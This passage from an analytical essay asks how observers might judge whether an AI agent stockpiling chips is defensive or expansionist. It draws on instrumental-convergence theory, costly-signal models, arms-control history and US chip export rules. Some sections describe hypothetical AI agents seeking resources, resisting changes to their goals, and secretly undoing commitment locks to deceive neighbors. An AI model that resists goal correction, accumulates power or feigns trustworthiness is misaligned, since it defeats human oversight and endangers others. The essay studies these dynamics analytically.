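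To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. An observer has no reason to expect the agent to want any one outcome more than another, and learning how much it wants one outcome doesn't help the observer predict how much it wants the others. The strength of each desire is as likely to be a given distance above the average as below it. Gallow proves that in any single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. It is therefore no more likely to buy chips than not to buy them.

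With three or more options, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one example, Gallow calculates probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent for choosing each of three options. But he sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance than the alternatives.

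Gallow finds something close to the result of Turner and colleagues when decisions come in a sequence. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. An agent with random desires will probably prefer to wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and many plans take a later one. He denies that this bias amounts to a preference for power or survival. The same bias would favor a round of Russian roulette over a safe choice if the safe choice ended the game and surviving the roulette led to another choice.

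Part of the disagreement is about what agents can care about. Gallow says that formal work on convergence, such as that of Turner and colleagues, often assumes that an agent cares only about where its actions lead. He allows agents to have preferences about the actions themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to collect more computers, even if it could calculate faster afterwards. Gallow concludes that it will take empirical work to find out what real systems want, and so which assumption is closer to the truth. He assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random, but accepts that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task.

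If Gallow is right, an observer may learn more from a stockpile than she would under strong convergence, where almost any agent would gather one. Suppose that only 30 percent of security seekers and 60 percent of expansionists would build up a large supply of general-purpose chips. The likelihood ratio is 2, and her estimate that the agent is an expansionist rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. But the figures could equally be 30 percent for both, and then she would learn nothing. Weak convergence allows the two groups to differ but doesn't show that they do. Also, a security seeker with dangerous neighbors has a reason to want defenses whatever else it wants, so it isn't a random draw from the space of desires.

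The same literature also considers whether an agent will keep its goals, which affects how long an inference about its purpose stays valid. Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favor keeping them in many simple decisions, which partly supports Bostrom's view that agents would resist changes to their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an observer who correctly identifies a security seeker this year can be less sure that the agent will still be one next year.

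### Signals that an expansionist could not afford

A security seeker could tell others its purpose, but an expansionist would say the same thing, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it. A security seeker could instead send a costly signal, which is an action that a trustworthy party can take but an untrustworthy one cannot, or at least would not want to, because it would lose too much.

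The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this idea to the security dilemma in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's theory, as Acharya and Ramsay summarize it in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), states differ in how much they want to change the status quo, and the trust between them can rise or fall. He shows that trustworthy states can often distinguish themselves from untrustworthy ones. When states deal with each other repeatedly, they can use costly gestures to reduce even very high initial distrust to a manageable level.

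A toy model shows what such a gesture has to achieve. An agent can lock some of its resources into defense, so that it can no longer use them to attack, perhaps through limits built into its chips. The lock costs *c* and earns trust worth *B*, since neighbors who trust the agent might trade with it or reduce their own forces. Giving up the ability to attack costs a security seeker *v<sub>S</sub>* and an expansionist *v<sub>A</sub>*. The lock separates them if

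*v<sub>S</sub>* < *B* − *c* < *v<sub>A</sub>*

Let *B* be 10, *c* be 2, *v<sub>S</sub>* be 3 and *v<sub>A</sub>* be 12. After subtracting 2 for the lock, the trust is worth 8. A security seeker gives up something worth 3 to get it, for a net gain of 5. An expansionist would have to give up something worth 12, for a net loss of 4, so it declines. In this model, an observer who sees the lock can lower her estimate of expansionism from 20 percent to zero.

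Now suppose the owner can secretly undo the lock at a cost of 1. An expansionist can install it, gain the observer's trust, then undo it and keep its ability to attack. Its profit is 10 − 2 − 1, or 7, more than an honest security seeker makes. Both kinds of owner would install the lock, so the observer's estimate would stay at 20 percent. Even the security seeker would have a reason to undo its lock, because the ability to attack is worth 3 to it and regaining that ability costs only 1. Cheating would be unprofitable for an expansionist only if undoing the lock cost at least *B* − *c*, which is 8.

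Neighbors might notice the change and withdraw their trust. The owner would then get only part of the 10, but would still gain by cheating if it collected more than 3 before they reacted. Conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a resource from one use to another, therefore matters. A lock that takes a year to undo in plain view could be a good signal even if undoing it requires few resources. Delegates at Geneva had a similar problem with fixed guns that an owner could quickly make mobile.

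The signal can also fail without anyone undoing the lock, because the other numbers can change. An expansionist with a second, hidden data center gives up much less by locking the first. If its *v<sub>A</sub>* falls from 12 to 5, it will accept the lock and come out 3 ahead. Forts on one frontier fail as a signal in the same way if their owner plans to attack across another.

A frightened security seeker has the opposite problem. If its ability to strike back is what keeps its neighbors from attacking, it might lose 9 instead of 3 by giving that ability up, and it will refuse the lock for entirely defensive reasons. Evan Braden Montgomery's *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) centers on this difficulty, arguing that gestures large enough to reassure an adversary tend to make the state offering them more vulnerable. A refusal is also harder to interpret when security seekers sometimes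 refuse. If every expansionist and 30 percent of security seekers would refuse, a refusal raises the observer's estimate that she is dealing with an expansionist from 20 percent to 45 percent, so a security seeker is still slightly more likely.

Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if the other has not. An agent could lock a tenth of its chips, wait for a response and then lock another tenth. But an expansionist could also take the early steps without giving up much, so an observer should not read much into them until the total is large enough to be a serious loss.

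Even a convincing signal of peaceful intentions may not bring cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay study two countries that each decide whether to cooperate. If attacking has the advantage, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if defending has the advantage, each would like to cooperate as long as the other does too. At least one of them reads the offense–defense balance slightly inaccurately. A country can still be certain whether attacking or defending has the advantage, but not of everything the other believes about its beliefs.

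A country will not cooperate if its reading clearly indicates that attacking has the advantage. A country with a slightly better reading thinks there is about an even chance that the other's reading is worse than its own, and that the other will therefore refuse. If it would lose more by cooperating alone than it would gain by returning cooperation, it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each better reading in turn. Acharya and Ramsay prove that under these conditions neither country ever cooperates, even if both are certain that defending has the advantage and that the other is trustworthy. They treat the endless chain of doubts about doubts as a metaphor for leaders' fears, and do not suggest that anyone literally reasons this way.

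Talking beforehand often fails to help. Acharya and Ramsay find that if only one country can speak, and it has a limited number of possible messages, the outcome is the same as if it had said nothing. They also find conditions in which neither country cooperates even though both can speak. A lock that holds has an advantage over a message because it removes some of the owner's means of attack, which makes a neighbor safer whatever it believes about the owner's intentions.

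## Four features that make military and civilian use hard to tell apart

Nobody has measured how much more often expansionists acquire a given resource than security seekers do. The closest data are on how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe studied how this affected arms control for 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Their results bear on an AI agent's purpose only indirectly, because a military use may be defensive. But an observer who cannot tell whether a plant makes reactor fuel or bombs is unlikely to know whether its owner wants bombs to deter an attack or to launch one.

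### A pickup truck and a railway gun

Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology by four attributes: its physical characteristics, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly an owner can convert it from civilian to military use. Two cases in their appendix are near opposite extremes.

A "technical", a pickup truck with a heavy weapon on its bed, is hard to identify as a weapon for four reasons. The truck is the same vehicle that a farmer drives, a militia can convert it without a special factory, it can travel in ordinary traffic, and fighters can quickly mount the gun or take it off.

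A railway gun was an artillery piece on a railcar, and armies used them heavily in the First World War. The gun was too big to hide, and some needed more than a thousand people to fire and maintain them. An ordinary railcar could not withstand the recoil, so engineers had to design special wagons or anchors to absorb it, and building a new wagon was quicker than converting an old one.

The attributes matter because they determine how much an owner gives up by disguising a weapon. Navies could once make a metal warship look like a merchant vessel, but the changes made it a worse warship. A visible feature has a high likelihood ratio, and so is good evidence of a military purpose, if a military owner can hardly do without it and a civilian owner has no use for it. When the four attributes support different conclusions, Vaynman and Volpe decide case by case which matters most.

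### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

If two uses look alike from outside, a state can ask to send inspectors. The other state's decision depends partly on what else the inspectors would see. Vaynman and Volpe call this second dimension integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across a country's economy and armed forces. They judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread more easily.

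Inspections expose much more when a technology has many uses than when it has few. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones but allow all others. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check for armed ones may also learn where to bomb the factory and how many unarmed military drones it could make in a war. She may see a new power system that her own country's companies would like to copy. If the other state uses the same components in its other weapons, she may find weaknesses in those too.

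Vaynman and Volpe combine the two dimensions into four zones. They split five of the 24 technologies into two periods each because those technologies' attributes changed, which makes 29 episodes.

| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | "Permissive zone". States reached agreements in both episodes. | Detecting violations is the main problem. States reached agreements in three of six episodes. |
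| **Many uses** | Protecting secrets is the main problem. All 16 episodes have agreements, but in three of them the victors of a war imposed the terms. | "Dead zone". States reached an agreement in one of five episodes, with no way to verify it. |

A technology is in the dead zone when states need close inspection to detect cheating, but such inspection would reveal more than they will accept. The technologies in this zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention.

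### What the 29 episodes can prove

Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study of each technology, rated the technology high or low on each dimension, and looked at whether states had agreed to limit it and how they checked compliance. They count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory and one, modern biotechnology, as moderate support. They count five as neutral (early firearms, hypersonic vehicles, airships, railway guns and torpedoes) because other causes could explain the outcome. They count none as evidence against the theory.

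States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 episodes in which military and civilian uses looked different, but in only four of the 11 in which they looked alike. When the uses looked different, integration did not affect whether states reached an agreement. It mainly affected verification, since states often relied on their own intelligence, as they did under the interwar naval treaties, or restricted where inspectors could go.

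The evidence that integration prevents agreements is weaker. States reached three agreements in six episodes for the niche technologies and one in five for the dead zone, but these counts depend on a debatable choice. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical weapons and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical weapons with the niche technologies, because the weapons have a niche military role. States did agree to intrusive inspections for chemical weapons, so moving these weapons to the dead zone would give it two agreements in six episodes, compared with two in five for the niche technologies.

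The same team also produced both the ratings and the theory, and it knew how each negotiation had ended. Some evidence counts twice, because when a government says it cannot verify a ban, Vaynman and Volpe may use the statement to show both that the technology's military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and that this was why the talks failed. A government that simply wanted to keep its weapons could have said the same thing.

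The study measures agreements, and two governments can sign one while badly misjudging each other's purposes, so even a perfect correlation would not show how well observers judged those purposes. The most useful evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart while the same two governments were negotiating over them.

### Rockets

In the early 1960s American intelligence could find the main Soviet space launch sites but could not tell the space and missile programs apart, because both used the same rockets and launch facilities. The rocket that carried the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 was a modified version of a missile that had entered service that August. The United States also launched its early Mercury space capsules on modified missiles.

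In 1964 the United States supported a freeze on American and Soviet long-range missiles and some other weapons. Either side could have evaded the freeze by stockpiling space rockets and converting them into missiles. As Vaynman and Volpe describe the proposal, each side could build as many space rockets as it liked, but it would have to declare the factories, announce its production plans, say how it would use each rocket, and let observers examine the rocket before launch. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

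By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets were easy to tell apart. The superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, and later put some on mobile launchers. Space rockets had become bigger and still stood on open pads at well-known sites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate distinguished the two without difficulty, and in arms talks that decade the United States stopped demanding inspections.

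The engineering was still similar, but military and civilian users had different needs. A missile has to survive an attack and launch at short notice, whereas a space rocket can wait days for good weather. A state could have disguised its missiles as space rockets by leaving them on open pads, but an enemy could then have destroyed them easily.

Better spy satellites may also have helped. Vaynman and Volpe argue that satellites had little to do with the change, and American analysts had already located the main launch sites by 1962. But Vaynman and Volpe also write that the differences in deployment became easier to see as satellites improved. Verification was also not the only obstacle to a freeze in 1964. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, which gave it another reason to refuse. Some American officials privately worried about what foreign inspectors would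 learn from American warheads. The case is therefore better evidence that visible differences can make inspections unnecessary than that these differences produced the treaties of the 1970s.

A silo also revealed only that the rocket inside was a weapon, not whether its owner meant to fire first.

The difference between space rockets and missiles may be shrinking again. Mobile launchers and solid fuel had been typical of missiles, but Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and used a solid-fuel rocket in a satellite launch test in 2022.

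### Satellites

Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart during the same years. In the 1960s each satellite could do only a few things, and observers could often work out which. Spy satellites usually flew over the poles, so that the Earth's rotation brought new territory into view on each pass. In 1969 an American analyst concluded that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information.

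The United States and the Soviet Union had by then signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for verification. American officials expected their own intelligence to detect any violation big enough to matter. They also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, since missiles could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively.

During the 1970s engineers built more capable spacecraft, including some that could maneuver close to other objects and dock with them. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When American and Soviet officials began discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet side frequently asked to include the Space Shuttle. Vaynman and Volpe report that the Americans considered the shuttle civilian and refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check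 this. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons.

Inspectors could have settled some of these doubts. But both countries' armed forces had come to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that giving the Soviets access to American space systems could create an unacceptable risk of exposing sensitive information. Further talks in the 1980s also ended without a ban.

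Bad relations alone do not explain the failure. The two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalled, and another missile treaty, with intrusive inspections, in 1987. Another possible explanation is that they may have valued anti-satellite weapons too much to give them up. The Soviet Union began testing anti-satellite systems in the mid-1970s, and the United States tested one successfully in 1985.

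The same problem now arises with equipment for removing debris from space. In 2018 a British project tested a net and a small harpoon for catching it. An operator could use similar equipment against a working satellite.

### Nuclear fuel plants

All four features make civilian nuclear fuel plants hard to tell apart from military ones, yet many states let foreign inspectors into them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a fast chain reaction. Most modern reactors need 3 to 5 percent. A plant that enriches uranium to that level can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. Other plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and their owners can put it into new fuel or weapons.

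An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant, but that its activities were "usually impossible to determine without inspection". An inspector learns more by measuring what goes in and what comes out than by looking at the building. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1965 American plan to inspect enrichment plants by measuring their electricity, uranium supply, declared product and waste.

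A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, and its waste still contains 0.2 percent uranium-235. Since the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in either the product or the waste,

*tonnes of product = 100 × (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ (percentage of uranium-235 in the product − 0.2)*

The plant could produce about 13 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, or little more than half a tonne of bomb material enriched to 90 percent. The same machines could make either, but an inspector with accurate measurements could tell which the plant was making.

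The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept these inspections because nuclear technology is niche, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also thought that letting Moscow confirm they were not secretly building a bomb would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

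The measurements work only at plants that inspectors know about. After Iraq's secret weapons program was exposed in the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared activities, but only in states that agreed to them. The treaty also lets states produce and accumulate bomb-usable material under inspection. Inspectors can establish that a state has not built a bomb yet, but not whether it intends to.

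New production methods could make the purpose of a nuclear program easier or harder to identify. Volpe (2019), in *Dual-use Distinguishability*, considers 3D printing, which nuclear companies were starting to use for reactor parts. If energy and weapons programs came to rely on the same printers, an investment in energy could look like a weapons program. But Volpe suggests that because the printers are digital, they might make peaceful activity more transparent, presumably by leaving records that others could check.

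Earlier technologies had mixed effects. Gas centrifuges led some governments to consider or use military force against uranium enrichment plants. Light-water reactors, as they spread, gave states a way to show that they wanted only energy. An owner may therefore be able to show its purpose by choosing the version of a technology that others can interpret more easily. Volpe's argument about 3D printing is a hypothesis, and he proposes indicators for testing it later.

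### Conversion time as warning time

Of the four attributes, conversion speed matters even to an observer who has given up on judging the owner's intentions. If conversion is slow, she can wait and respond once it begins. The warning she gets is

*warning time = conversion time − delay in noticing*

Vaynman and Volpe call the conversion period a "window of observation" but do not estimate it in days, so the following figures are invented. Suppose an owner needs 300 days to convert a civilian factory to make weapons. Inspectors visit every 90 days and take 20 days to interpret what they find. If the owner starts just after a visit, the inspectors notice after 110 days, which leaves 190 days of warning. That is enough for a neighbor that needs 120 days to prepare its defenses. Visits every 160 days would still give the neighbor those 120 days.

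Now suppose conversion takes only 60 days. An owner who starts just after a visit will finish before the inspectors return. If the owner starts at a random time, the inspectors have a 44 percent chance of arriving within the first 40 days, which they must do to finish their analysis before the conversion is complete. More frequent visits would improve the chance of noticing, but even inspectors who lived at the factory and recognized the change instantly could give only 60 days of warning to a neighbor that needs 120.

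When an agent can quickly convert its stockpile to military use, its neighbor must either respond faster or prepare its defenses in advance. If those defenses could also be used to attack, preparing them may frighten the stockpile's owner. A short conversion time can therefore create a security dilemma between two agents that both want peace, even if they watch each other carefully.

A stockpile can also shorten the conversion time. Suppose a state needs ten months to enrich natural uranium for a bomb and two more to build the bomb. If it already has a large stock of reactor fuel, much of the enrichment is done, and finishing it might take only three months. The warning time, before subtracting any delay in noticing, falls from twelve months to five. Even if the fuel is entirely for electricity, its quantity affects how quickly a neighbor must plan to react.

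The calculation also assumes that conversion leaves a visible sign. Workers rebuilding a factory for 300 days are hard to miss, but an owner may need only a few hours to give its chips a new task, and nothing outside the building has to change.

### The resources left out of the study

Vaynman and Volpe's list of 24 technologies includes only things that can be weapons in themselves or can carry them. It excludes components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support systems such as railroads, and means of production such as factories. These exclusions cover most of what an AI agent would stockpile, and money isn't on the list either.

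The paper's appendix includes "a quick coding" of some of the excluded technologies. It rates 10 of the 12 examples as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, including semiconductors, electricity, industrial manufacturing and high-performance computers. Only stealth and communication technologies are rated as easy to distinguish. These ratings would put an AI agent's main physical resources in the dead zone, alongside cyber weapons.

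This suggests an answer about those resources but does not test it. Vaynman and Volpe give no case studies to support the quick ratings. They also warn that adding the excluded technologies would probably exaggerate how much technology matters. States have had little reason to limit one another's electricity or railroads, so the lack of a treaty is not evidence that verification was too hard. Their forecast that arms control over military AI will fail is also a prediction from the theory.

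The quick ratings also cover very broad categories. "Semiconductors" includes both the chip in a washing machine and those in a large data center, and an observer may be able to tell some of these apart even if the category as a whole is uninformative. The rating for 3D printing is low, although Volpe argued in 2019 that the technology could make peaceful programs easier to recognize. Rockets became distinguishable because of where their owners put them, though their engineering changed little. The same could happen with computers if some uses required a different kind of site.

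The appendix describes one real attempt to inspect the means of production. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to stop German industry from making prohibited arms, and Germany had little choice but to let them in because it had just lost. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors had instructions to separate general machinery from machinery built specially for war, such as artillery lathes, but many machines could do both jobs. One company, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Much of Germany's machinery stayed in place, so the inspectors had to keep making surprise visits to check that factories had not secretly resumed making weapons.

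## Chips: what the hardware shows and what it leaves open

An AI agent would mostly want one kind of chip, the AI accelerator, which does the same simple arithmetic on a huge quantity of numbers at once. Accelerators differ in ways an inspector can measure, and the US government has spent four years trying to define the dangerous ones by those measurements.

### Why one chip can do so many jobs

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with instructions for combining them with an input. If the input is text, software first turns it into numbers. The accelerator multiplies these by the parameters and adds up the results, over and over, until it has numbers that software can turn into text. Running a finished model this way is called inference. In training, the accelerator does the same multiplications, compares the output with the desired one, and does more multiplications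 to work out how each parameter should change.

Searching software for flaws is also inference. The model takes in a program's code and describes a possible flaw, perhaps with an input that makes the program fail. An owner needs both the description and the input to repair the program or to break into a computer running it. For a repair, the input proves that the flaw is real and later shows whether the fix worked. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic in both cases, and when a customer asks for a recipe.

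The owner can switch the chips from one of these jobs to another without rebuilding anything, by stopping one program, copying a different model's parameters into the chips' memory and starting another program. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. If a storage system can send each chip ten gigabytes a second, filling that memory takes about 14 seconds. At one gigabyte a second, it takes less than two and a half minutes. A large cluster would need longer if thousands of chips had to load from the same storage, and the owner might first want to save unfinished work. But if the chips are already running a model that helps customers write software, the owner may only have to give that model a different instruction.

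A hardware inspector therefore gets almost no warning of a switch. She may get more if the owner doesn't yet have a model capable of attacking anyone, because training one can take weeks or months. But the chips would look the same throughout, so she would have to learn about the training some other way.

### What each feature rules out

Accelerators differ in how precisely they handle numbers. Engineers measure precision in bits, and more bits allow more digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need 64 bits, whereas AI models usually work well with 16, 8 or fewer. Designers can fit more low-precision arithmetic onto a chip of the same size, so some accelerators are very fast at 8 bits and slow at 64. A stockpile of these would be a poor choice for simulating a warhead. That is evidence about one kind of weapons work, but an AI model running on the same chips might still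 help with weapons.

Memory affects how large a model a chip can hold and how fast the model runs. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes up two bytes, so an H200 could hold at most about 70 billion parameters. Training takes much more memory, because the chip must also store the information it uses to adjust each parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a single H200 could train a model with at most about nine billion parameters.

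Memory speed often matters more for inference than arithmetic speed. A model with 50 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at 16 bits, and a simple model of this kind has to read all its parameters from memory to write each token (a small piece of text). The H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, enough for 48 tokens. Each token also takes about 100 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do 989.5 trillion a second, enough for nearly 9,900 tokens. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time when one user is waiting for one answer. Companies reduce this idle time by answering many users together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Training also processes a lot of text per reading, so an owner who bought chips with very fast memory and modest arithmetic speed was probably planning to run models more than to train them.

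Links between chips matter most for training large models, because thousands of chips may work on the same model and have to combine their results every few seconds. Suppose each chip computes for two seconds and then has to exchange ten gigabytes before it can continue. A link that carries 100 gigabytes a second adds a tenth of a second, while one that carries one gigabyte a second adds ten seconds and leaves the chips waiting 83 percent of the time. Slow links do much less harm to inference if each chip or small group of chips can hold its own copy of the model. An inspector who found slow links could reasonably conclude that the cluster would be bad at training large models, which is why some proposals for verifying AI agreements would limit links.

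Some designers build chips only for inference, with low-precision arithmetic and just enough memory for a finished model. These chips limit how quickly their owner could produce a more capable model. The owner could still use them to help train one, because developers often train a model on many of its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference.

None of these features separates attack from defense. An inference chip can run a model that looks for flaws in its owner's software or in someone else's. A training cluster can produce a better model for either purpose. Slow links might reassure a neighbor who fears that the owner's abilities will grow, but not one who fears what the owner's current model can do. A neighbor who learns that a cluster is for inference still has to estimate how much more often expansionists build them than security seekers do, and there is no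 obvious reason to expect a large difference.

A designer could go further and make a chip that ran only one model. If that model sorted junk mail, the chip would be almost harmless. But many narrow models could do harm. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Giulio Corsi, Kyle Kilian and Richard Mallah give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can use it to find new treatments, but others could use it to design harmful biological agents. An agent that stockpiled only junk-mail chips would send a clear signal, but it would give up nearly everything it wanted chips for.

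### The American attempt to draw a line by design

The most detailed attempt to identify dangerous AI chips by their design is in US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists the military uses the bureau feared, including combat drones, battlefield awareness, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.

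A country defending itself would also want several of these. The bureau was trying to keep powerful chips from a rival and had no need to separate attack from defense. Its rules therefore test an easier question, whether a chip's design shows that the chip has any military importance.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the greatest number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip could in theory multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length is the precision of the numbers. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest TPP counts. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits.

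The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic silicon. The bureau added it in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise have evaded a limit on powerful chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives these thresholds:

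| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| More powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. This is more than three times the first threshold, so the chip is in the more powerful category whatever its density. If its logic silicon covered 800 square millimeters, its performance density would be about 20, and it would also meet the second test.

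Density affects how less powerful chips are classified. A chip with a TPP of 1,700 and 200 square millimeters of advanced silicon has a density of 8.5, which puts it in the more powerful category. If a designer spread the same performance over 800 square millimeters, the density would be 2.1 and neither category would cover the chip. The larger chip would be more expensive to make but would do the same arithmetic. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside both categories at any density. Eleven chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would have more total processing performance than an H200, although they would need good links between them to do the same work.

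The thresholds also exempt chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 600 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6.7. It is in the more powerful category if its maker sells it for data centers, but in neither category if its maker designs and sells it for gaming computers. The bureau had a sensible reason for the exception, since consumer chips keep improving and would otherwise cross the thresholds. But the arithmetic could be identical in both products, and a buyer could still put gaming chips in a data center.

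Under the 2025 text, a factory or packaging company that wanted to export certain advanced logic chips had to presume that they were in the more powerful category and meant for data centers, even though a factory has the full layout of every chip it makes. An approved or authorized designer could overcome this presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. Otherwise, the main way was to show that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The final customer's word was not enough. The bureau may have worried less that factories couldn't interpret the designs than that customers would lie.

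### The same chip under different rules

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a license to sell an H200 to China. That month, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is just below the TPP limit, at 20,800, and has a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

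The H200 had not changed. The new conditions were mostly about buyers and quantities. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient had to screen its users, and the exporter had to list remote users connected to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A laboratory in the United States also had to test a sample of the chips, which could confirm how fast they were but not how they would be used.

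The bureau went further in November 2026 with an interim rule on renting computing power remotely. A company that cannot import accelerators can still use them over the internet if a data center in another country rents them out. The rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

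The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million total TPP to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centers count together if they share resources and balance their work as a single system.

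At 15,832 per chip, 758 H200s are enough to exceed the threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate of about 750. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 758 of them would draw a little over one megawatt. Two suspicious AI agents might each build a one-gigawatt data center, which would draw roughly a thousand times as much, so both would be far over the threshold whatever they intended.

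Two details of the rule show that the bureau expects to learn little from the chips themselves. First, the rule does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems often run on accelerators, so whether the same hardware needs a license can depend on the software. Second, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner starts using them to serve restricted customers. Suppliers must also consider whom their customers serve, because the rule covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

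Location still matters too. Before November, exporters needed licenses to send advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among certain preapproved organizations. The rule also formally repealed a broader scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced, including a control on exporting the parameters of some advanced models.

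Officials therefore still use the thresholds to decide which chips to watch. To decide which sales are dangerous, they ask who will use the chips, where, in what numbers, and sometimes for what purpose. This supports the weak claim about stockpiles over the strong one. An official can infer from an H200's design that its owner could train or run a powerful model, but needs other evidence of what the owner intends to do with it.

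That evidence has limits. Export officials wanted rules that companies could follow and that would not ruin American chipmakers, so they may have ignored technical differences that a suspicious neighbor would care about. They also sorted customers by nationality, but whether a company has its headquarters in China or Texas doesn't reliably show whether it wants chips for peaceful purposes.

### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

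For an independent AI agent, the difference between attack and defense matters most in computer security, since the agent could attack through a network without moving any hardware. In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) expects language models' ability to find software flaws to help defenders more than attackers. Defense now costs much more than attack, so he thinks defenders have more to gain. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's data and demand payment, depend on easy targets, so even patchy use of AI defenses might make some of their attacks unprofitable.

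Corsi and colleagues lean the other way, arguing that an attacker can often exploit an existing weakness with little planning, while a defender has to coordinate protection across many systems and keep adapting it. Neither side has measurements to settle the disagreement. Rohlf accepts that defenses do nothing if people don't adopt them, and that AI models may create more vulnerable software than they secure.

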